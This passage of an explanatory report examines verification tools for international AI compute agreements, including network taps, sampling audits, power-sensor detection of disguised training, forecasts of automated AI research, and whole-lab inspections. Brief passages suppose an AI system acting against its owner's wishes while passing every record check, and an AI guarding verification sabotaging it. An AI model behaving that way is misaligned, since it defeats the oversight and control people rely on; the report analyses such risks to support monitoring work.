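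Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed computers unnecessary. These mathematical proofs let anyone check that a calculation was done correctly without learning the secret data used in it. Producing a proof takes far longer than doing the calculation itself. In a test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had processed one text of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting it co-hosted in May, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

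### How many records to check

The verifier does not need to check many records. If a fraction *f* of the records hide a violation that an inspection would recognise, then the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For example, if 0.1 percent of records hide a violation, checking 3,000 records at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^3000).

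| Records checked | Chance of finding a violation in 1% of records | In 0.1% of records | In 0.01% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 63% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more samples than a small one. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Sampling 3,000 of these requests, fewer than one in five million, gives a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation that affects 0.1 percent of requests. If the violation continues the next day and the verifier repeats the audit, the chance of detecting it in at least one of the two audits rises to 99.8 percent.

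However, 0.1 percent of 17 billion is 17 million requests a day. If a forbidden project needed only 17,000 requests a day, or one in a million, a daily audit of 3,000 samples would have a 0.3 percent chance of detecting it. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations but poor at catching small ones. That weakness is acceptable if small violations are harmless, but Cankaya leaves open how much secret computing would matter.

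The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of success with 3,000 samples falls from 95 to 78 percent.

### Hidden data centres and missing records

Random sampling covers only the records the taps have captured. Cankaya leaves hidden data centres out of the design but agrees with a commenter that the two sides would also need a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya suspects that the solution is more political than technical.

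Even in a declared data centre, taps could miss some work. Data moves between chips in the same server, between servers and between buildings. As Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a tap at one level of the network can miss traffic at the levels below. For inference, it may be enough to tap the traffic in and out of groups of a few hundred chips. Training can involve an entire data centre, so the verifier would have to tap the traffic in and out of the whole centre or tap much faster connections inside it.

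A prover might also try to get information past the taps by other physical routes, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya aims to make these routes too slow to be useful for large-scale AI work, and does not expect anyone to block them completely. Shielding, filters and deliberate interference would all help. Nobody has yet built versions of these defences cheap enough for ordinary data centres, because existing products are made for small rooms that hold government secrets.

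A verifier could also look for hidden work by filling a computer's memory with random data and then quickly asking for random pieces back. A machine that can return every piece in time has no room left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a related proposal that would avoid modifying or replacing data-centre hardware. Amodo has begun experiments on wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over a network can show whether the data is in one server's memory or its neighbour's.

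### False alarms and excuses

When a re-run doesn't match the record, the verifier can't tell why from the mismatch alone. The prover may have cheated, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in the data, or the checking software may have a bug. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but it won't deter cheating if the verifier accepts every excuse.

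Under Cankaya's rules, the prover fails a challenge if it cannot produce the data behind a hash or produces data that does not match. A re-run that gives a different answer only starts an investigation, as does a disagreement between the sealed clusters. Such disagreements also create a risk for the prover, because a dishonest verifier could make its own cluster disagree to leak one bit of secret information. The two sides would therefore need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

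Suppose 0.1 percent of records hide a violation and the verifier checks 3,000, so about three of them contain one. If the inspection software also wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant records, it will raise about 30 false alarms. Only about one in eleven flagged records will be a real violation, and a cheater can plausibly dismiss it as another mistake. If the software wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of compliant records, the verifier can expect about ten real violations for every false alarm, which makes that excuse much weaker.

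Limits that need little judgement should therefore produce fewer false alarms. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is much easier than deciding whether a long conversation amounts to forbidden AI research. This is a problem for the narrow limits that better tools are supposed to make possible, because they are the most likely to depend on what the computing is for.

Commenters on the draft argued that a cheater could keep its violations at about the same level as the ordinary errors until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya proposes that the two sides first test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end with a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves those investigations for later because it treats them as partly a political question. But one commenter replied that the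 false-alarm rate is a property of the detector and limits what any investigation can establish. That seems right, so engineers should measure the rate before diplomats negotiate the investigation procedure.

Cankaya's design also relies on deterrence, which works only on someone who fears the consequences of being caught. Another commenter pointed out that the cheater might be an AI system acting against its owner's wishes. A treaty might not deter such a system, and its records could pass every check that they came from the declared model.

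### Tests of power sensors

Power sensors are easier to test than a complete system of taps and sealed computers, and researchers published several results in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software that recognises AI training from power data would still work if the operator tried to disguise the training. Researchers have since started testing this.

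In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

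They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, although it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would catch a new disguise.

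In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach, using software that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are encouraging but come from a very small test. Kimpson used one small model on a single chip, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. The chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during the half hour of permitted work, but that is too short to rule out a rate of up to six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

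The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the prover's chips. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the alarm may sound almost constantly, which at least shows that something is wrong. If the prover corrupts the recording, the detector may miss hidden training with no sign of trouble. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control how the recording is made and regularly test the detector on training they know about. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

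Another question is how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. The difficulty is that the same calculation can use different amounts of energy depending on how the chip performs it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit from the energy available:

hidden work ≤ (*U* × *D* + *S*) / *c*

Here *D* is the amount of declared work and *U* is the uncertainty about how much energy each unit of it needs. *S* is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling, and *c* is the least energy a unit of hidden work could need.

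In an invented example, a company declares 100 units of work, each of which could need between 1 and 1.2 joules. A meter reading of 120 joules is consistent with that declaration. But if the declared work used only 100 joules, and hidden work can use as little as half a joule per unit, the remaining 20 joules were enough for 40 hidden units.

Power meters alone performed poorly in measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity for the declared type of calculation. The figure can exceed 100 percent because a chip can do some types of calculation faster than others. They also found a way to run the chip that hid work equal to at least 41 percent. The 116 percent limit fell to 5.9 percent if the verifier could re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it needed and the prover faced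 some further restrictions.

Sensors and re-running could therefore support each other. Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it should need. If the sensors show that the chips used more, that would be a sign of work missing from the records.

### Pilots and testbeds in 2026

Amodo's pilot re-runs declared work using DiFR, a method that can tolerate small rounding differences because it checks for statistical agreement between the original and re-run answers. Amodo also hosts the H200 hardware used in the sensor experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp, so much of the new evidence depends on one company's equipment.

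Lucid Computing gives more details of its testbed in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The startup is fitting verification equipment to two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The system will check claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. Lucid will not see in advance how the institute plans to attack the system.

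The project is due to last 18 months. One of its goals is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could conceal the work of 10,000. Lucid calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Lucid also relays Amodo's ratings of the field from a regular progress report. The algorithms for re-running work have advanced a lot, but Amodo rates four other parts as not on track: the security of the computers that do the re-running, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody had started adversarial tests of a re-running system.

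Researchers who want to try their own equipment in a working data centre can apply to use a site in Sunnyvale, California, according to Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. Access is free if they promise to publish their results, but the site has only one cabinet, and AI chips are not guaranteed.

The next table places the main technical tools on the five stages from idea to installation.

| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | What is still missing |
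|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Installed in some chips | Protection against states with physical access, and enough capacity for the largest models |
| Network taps that send hashes | Ordinary taps on sale, but the version for mutual distrust is at the design or early prototype stage | A complete device, and a reliable way to install it |
| Re-running inference | Prototype | Adversarial tests of a whole system |
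| Re-running training | Idea | A practical way to check samples |
| Sealed auditing environment | Idea, with simpler precedents in nuclear inspections | A working model that both sides would accept |
| Power sensors | Prototype, with early adversarial tests on single chips | Tests on large clusters, and against opponents who adapt |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype for smaller models | Much lower costs |

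None of the tools designed for rival states has reached the fourth stage, in which factories produce a tested version that both sides trust. Confidential computing is already in use, but it has not passed the third stage. Participants in the AViD workshop thought that many approaches were not ready for use at scale, though they saw rapid progress in confidential computing and cryptographic proofs.

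The field of technical AI verification is very small. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work in it. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop, but many presumably work mainly on related subjects such as cryptography and computer security.

The cost of equipment is another obstacle. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute wants the US government and AI companies to set up a consortium that would share test equipment and build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the computing.

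The institute also proposes a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. If enough teams took part, the contest would give negotiators a measured estimate of how often skilled cheaters get caught, rather than one engineers calculated from their own designs.

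## Could the tools be ready before the capabilities are?

Researchers mostly expect usable verification tools to take one to five years. In November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. If both are right, the tools will arrive after the capabilities, but both estimates are uncertain.

### How long the tools would take

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Engineers would have to design simple monitoring hardware and install it in data centres, and governments would have to build a data centre that both sides had verified.

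Harack and colleagues based the estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that the rules might cover even secret military and intelligence work. Tools for a treaty that left out the secret work might take less time. But the few years start only when a serious effort does, and a field of about 50 people hardly qualifies as one.

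Scher and Thiergart gave separate lead times for several tools in November 2024:

| Tool | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including the time to replace enough old chips |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years to develop and test, then mass production |
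| Software that recognises training from power use or network traffic | Under 2 years, plus months to years to manufacture the sensors |

They gave no figure for a data centre that both rivals would trust, but thought it might take years of collaboration.

*Introducing Plan A*, a more recent Astral Codex Ten blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement, puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, at the optimistic end of this range. The blogger had recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

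The shortest figure, weeks or months, comes from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. It is Cankaya's target and covers only deployment, the last step. To meet it, Cankaya rules out unproven technology and anything without an existing supply chain, but still expects that taps on the fast connections inside a data centre would need to be phased in.

If designers meet that target, most of the wait will be for research and testing. More manufacturing capacity will not help if governments still do not trust the design.

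### When AI might automate its own research

Forecasts of automated AI research differ by several years. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate it fully by 2028. In METR's simple forecasting model, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks involved by 2032.

The AI Futures Project now expects these capabilities sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

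They used several methods, which gave different dates:

| Basis of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | Months after December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own model, adjusted to fit METR's latest findings | February 2027 | 2 |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | 7–9 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 | 7–12 |
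| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 18 |

Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The most important source was METR's study of the company. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It tracked a combined score on many tests, most of which had checkable answers. The score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

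METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

Each step is open to question. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR described the 80 percent as a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but removed the evidence for this from the public version. The Institute for Progress adds that independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI had shown no acceleration by August 2026. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's internal models are well ahead of those that outsiders can test.

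The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind several times in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the group's 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, METR's study implied an acceleration to which his model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance.

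The November forecast is a poor basis for a schedule, because the forecast can move by a year in three months and the next revision could move the date earlier or later. It may well be the best available, though, since it uses the newest evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that research on the tools takes 24 months, negotiation takes 12 and installation takes 6.

| Plan | Calculation | Limit and working checks in place |
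|---|---|---|
| Research, then negotiate, then install | 24 + 12 + 6 | Month 42 |
| Research and negotiate in parallel, then install | 24 + 6 | Month 30 |
| Start with finished tools | 12 + 6 | Month 18 |

Compared with working in parallel, having finished tools makes the difference between being too late and being in time only if the capability arrives between months 18 and 30. Both plans are too late if it arrives earlier and in time if it arrives later. Compared with doing everything in sequence, the window runs from month 18 to month 42.

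If month 0 is December 2026, month 18 is June 2028 and month 30 is June 2029. Nearly all the AI Futures Project's November dates fall before June 2028, so tools finished in months 18 to 30 would probably come too late. METR's forecast of 2032 falls after month 42 (June 2030), so even the slowest plan would be in time. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave even odds by the end of 2028, which is midway between months 18 and 30. His change of view in November therefore made finished tools look much less decisive, although nothing about the tools had changed.

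Nobody knows when the capability will arrive, so a planner has to work with probabilities. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of arriving before month 18, a 20 percent chance of arriving between months 18 and 30, and a 30 percent chance of arriving later. Finished tools would then have a 20 percent chance of changing the order.

The result depends on how long the negotiation takes. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack using AI, or a narrow escape from one, could get rivals to cooperate relatively quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. If such a scare cut the negotiation from 12 months to 3, finished tools would be in place by month 9, or September 2027. The parallel plan would still take 30 months, because the diplomats would be waiting for the engineers. Finished tools would then matter if the capabilities arrived between months 9 and 30, a period that includes several of the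 November forecasts.

Finished tools save less time when talks are slow. If negotiation took 24 months, both plans would finish in month 30 and the tools would save no time. In general, they save the difference between the research time and the negotiation time, so they are most valuable if governments ignore the problem for years and then suddenly want an agreement.

The parallel plan also assumes that governments will negotiate seriously over tools that do not yet exist. They have sometimes done so, as with the X-ray scanner for the INF Treaty. But if Washington or Beijing insisted on seeing a working system first, starting without finished tools would realistically mean following the 42-month sequence, so finishing them early would be more valuable.

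### Can small accelerations matter?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that getting a protective technology slightly sooner can matter a great deal when AI is advancing quickly. AI capabilities may change greatly within a few months, so a small speedup could put the protection in place before the danger arrives. One of their examples is AI that helps verify treaties, perhaps as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They add that anyone can speed up work on a useful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take widespread agreement.

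In the worked example, if the 20 percent chance is spread evenly over months 18 to 30, each month saved on research raises the chance that the parallel plan finishes in time by roughly 1.7 percentage points. Saving one month will most likely not change whether the tools or the capability comes first. It could still be worth far more than the effort it takes, given how few people now work on the tools and how much harm the capability might do.

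Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not think that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build profitable applications soon after they become possible. Extra effort might speed up the most profitable or fashionable applications by only weeks or months, but it might gain many months or even years for those with weaker commercial incentives or with obstacles that investors overlook.

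Most verification tools seem to be neglected applications. Without a treaty, few customers want to buy devices that prove compliance with one, and the Institute for Progress considers the technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. Confidential computing is an exception. Cloud customers already want it, so public money would probably speed it up less.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt were writing mainly about software. They recommend gathering training data, improving the programs built around AI models and giving useful projects more computing power. These steps might produce a better AI inspector, but someone would still have to manufacture network taps and persuade foreign defence ministries to trust them. They also suggest leaving some work until AI can do it easily. That is a reason to start verification work with physical devices, shared test sites and other tasks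 that AI cannot easily speed up.

### Why the tools may fall further behind

Training an AI model to a given level of ability takes less computing power every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. They warn that automated AI research could speed up these gains.

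At that rate, a forbidden model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 19,000 in month 18 of the worked example, 6,400 in month 30 and 2,100 in month 42, even if chips did not improve. A delay therefore makes verification harder as well as postponing it. By month 42, the violation would be near the lower limit of Baker and colleagues' methods, which are meant to catch projects using thousands of chips.

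A government cheating on a treaty could also divide its chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and think a government would accept a 30 percent higher cost to evade a treaty. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site of that size would not stand out.

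A treaty might not have to catch every such project. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most computing power is likely to keep the most capable AI, because better algorithms help large projects too. Parties that only want to limit the most advanced systems of the day can therefore concentrate on the largest users of computing power.

Meanwhile, the number of unmonitored chips is growing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, many through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The number left untraced may still be large. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before a deal, without the United States having unambiguous evidence. The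 median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, although American intelligence might later discover some of them.

If the world's stock of chips doubled during a year of delay and the hidden share stayed the same, the hidden stock would double too. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, the hidden chips could do about six times as much. According to a reply in the same discussion, secret projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has automated coding, and starting a year before that point looks workable. In the project's forecasts, automated coding comes before automated research, so if automated research arrives in 2027, the time to start has probably already passed.

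Engineers also don't know which rules their tools will have to check. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on large training runs, but they expected that the danger would sometimes come from running or adapting existing models. That would be much harder to monitor, since a small model can run on a laptop. Cankaya proposes recording what goes into and comes out of every AI calculation, so that inspectors could check a new rule by changing only their software. This should help with new rules for the same data centres, but not with computers that have no recording taps.

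Tests of dangerous abilities are also behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report, says in its *Summary* of the report that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

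Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the gap between AI's abilities and people's capacity to check them "verification asymmetry" and says it is widening. Taylor set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. The article is about testing models for safety rather than checking compliance with treaties, but the gap would affect some treaties too, because proving that a rival ran the agreed test is of little use if the test misses the danger. MIRI thinks evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed AI down, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants a slower pace for a similar reason. Limits on computing power depend less on such tests, so poor evaluations need not delay every kind of agreement.

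### Would the tools withstand superintelligence?

Scher and Thiergart think their mechanisms would probably fail in a world with AI far more capable than people. The strongest attack in the security study they cite would take roughly 1,000 people several years, on a budget of up to $1 billion. Only a few governments can mount such an attack today. If AI were as good as human experts, a major operation might instead involve 100,000 AI workers.

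Superintelligent AI might also break the codes that protect the records, or invent a way to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. If governments used AI to guard the system, it might sabotage the system for its own purposes. Defenders could use AI to strengthen some mechanisms, but they could not quickly replace monitoring hardware already in the chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that trying to design a system now that would withstand superintelligent AI is "likely futile".

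This is a strong argument against relying on the tools after superintelligence exists, but a weaker one against an agreement to prevent superintelligence, because the tools would then face only human attackers and the AI available when the limit took effect. The agreement would have to start early, though, and cover every project that might build superintelligence, so a tool that arrives a year late might be useless even if it works as designed.

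### What could speed the tools up

Most of the parts already exist, and some would be cheap. Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre, and taps on its internal connections about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The blog post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a first usable version, built around devices that can be fitted to existing data centres. Agreement on a design should save some duplicated work, but it isn't enough to predict how long it will take to find and fix the weaknesses.

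AI may speed up the research. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23 percent. Models that can do this should also be able to help write monitoring software and look for flaws in it.

They could also help with formal proof, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. Taylor notes that in 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently, and wants to build formal checks into public testing tools. Such proofs would be valuable between rivals because neither would have to trust whoever wrote them. Cankaya would distrust any foreign software that nobody could formally verify, and keeps the programming in the taps as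 simple as possible, which should make it easier to prove correct. But the proof would apply only to the program, and a chip with a hidden flaw could still run it incorrectly.

The same AI would also speed up the dangerous research. Suppose it halves the time for both kinds of research in the worked example. Work on the tools falls from 24 months to 12, so the parallel plan finishes in month 18 instead of month 30. The dangerous capability arrives in month 17 instead of month 34. The tools are now one month late instead of four months early, because AI doesn't shorten the negotiation or the installation. The people building the tools would need more than their default share of AI assistance to gain from it.

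More money and better organisation could help too. The Institute for Progress says no organisation is responsible for making sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. It proposes a consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The members would decide what they want to verify and by when, then fund the engineers needed to meet those dates.

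The consortium would offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying types of work from power readings or producing cryptographic proofs faster. Separately, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran Project Vela, would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would support the underlying science.

Philanthropists could start the consortium without the government, but the Institute for Progress thinks government involvement will probably be crucial, because competing companies may cooperate closely only if the government makes them. Officials also know better than engineers what an international agreement would need to check.

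The plan seems well suited to the problem, since money can relieve the shortages of staff and test equipment fairly quickly. But Congress and the agencies would need time to act on its recommendations. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that governments or companies might want a deal before the tools are finished, in which case intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

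## Could an agreement start without new tools?

Governments could start an agreement with inspectors instead of new devices. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, argue in AI Frontiers that the United States and China could verify a slowdown today by placing people inside each other's AI companies. Amodo disagrees and argues that the two countries need verification technology to slow down together. If Choussat and Khoja are right, governments do not have to wait until the tools are ready, and finishing them early matters less than it seems.

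### What the inspectors would see

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work in the other's AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment, and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing.

Most of these records already exist. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments to track their use of computing power. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read them. Since no team could read everything, AI agents would search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

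If a treaty prohibited AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and find out what each was for. They could also check how long AI agents worked without supervision and whether a person started every training run. To enforce a limit on post-training, they could look at the training data. A company that trains a model on programming exercises presumably wants it to program better, so a treaty could forbid such training and still allow training that makes models safer.

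A power sensor could not check most of these narrow limits. Someone who can read the code and talk to the engineer who wrote it is much more likely to learn what a training run is for.

This approach is weak because the records belong to the company under inspection. With its government's help, a company could leave a forbidden project out of the logs or describe it as something else. Inspectors could compare the logs with the number of chips, the electricity bills and what the staff tell them, but a careful cheat would make all of these match. Network taps should eventually make such fraud harder.

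### A trial at Anthropic

Anthropic has begun a milder version of this idea. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's staff.

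Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and the company cannot veto their conclusions.

METR's study of automated research at Anthropic, which ran from August to October, gives some idea of what insiders can learn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without private data could hardly have challenged Anthropic on that point.

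The public learned much less than the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence.

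Those terms may suit a nonprofit that the public trusts, but they would not work for two rival governments, because each would want its own inspectors to report what they saw.

The study was also small. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The study covered one company, which had agreed to cooperate. Foreign inspectors would have to watch several companies continuously, and some of the companies' staff might be trying to mislead them.

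AI agents could do much of the reading, but if the company supplies them, the inspectors are relying on the party they are checking. If the inspectors bring their own, the host country has to let a foreign AI system read nearly everything its companies know.

### Finding hidden projects

Inspectors also need to find undeclared projects. Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the leading chip makers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the number of chips made with the number they count at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Chip factories are few and hard to hide, so the production total should be fairly reliable.

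Establishing who has the chips now is harder. Chinese buyers have obtained restricted chips through smugglers and shell companies, and a sales record may show only the first buyer.

Even a very good count can miss many chips. Suppose suppliers have made 20 million chips and inspectors find 19.7 million, or 98.5 percent, which is the share the AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace. Nobody would know how many of the other 300,000 had broken and how many were in a secret data centre. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) insist on locating chips already in use for a similar reason, that even a small fraction of the world's supply is a large number of chips.

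Waiting for better tools would not solve this problem. Network taps and sealed auditing computers work only at sites that inspectors already know about.

### Are the secrets already lost?

Choussat and Khoja accept that whole-lab inspection would reveal trade secrets to inspectors, but they think a rival state can already steal most of them. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. Spies can bribe or threaten employees, or break into the company's networks. If a country tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up using stolen methods.

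Some evidence supports this. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood reports that all the major American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks". In such an attack, a developer opens fraudulent accounts, asks an American model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

But distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it. Anthropic's redactions suggest that at least one company thinks it still has methods worth hiding. The American government will not easily let Chinese officials read a model's code, because it already worries about foreigners using one. According to the think tank CFR, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security.

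During a slowdown the secrets would be less useful, because neither side could use them to train a forbidden model, but they would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. Inspectors might reveal enough to eliminate that lead, leaving the United States worse off after a failed agreement than before it.

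This unequal loss might make a deal more attractive to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade. Inspections would give China a way to catch up, which might make the threat less necessary. American negotiators would have to accept losing secrets in exchange for the deal.

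### Military work

Military work is a harder case, because AI companies work for their governments' armed forces and intelligence agencies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes this work as extensive, despite the companies' public quarrels with the Trump administration. CFR mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out cyberattacks, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese inspector with access to Anthropic's messages might read about operations against China.

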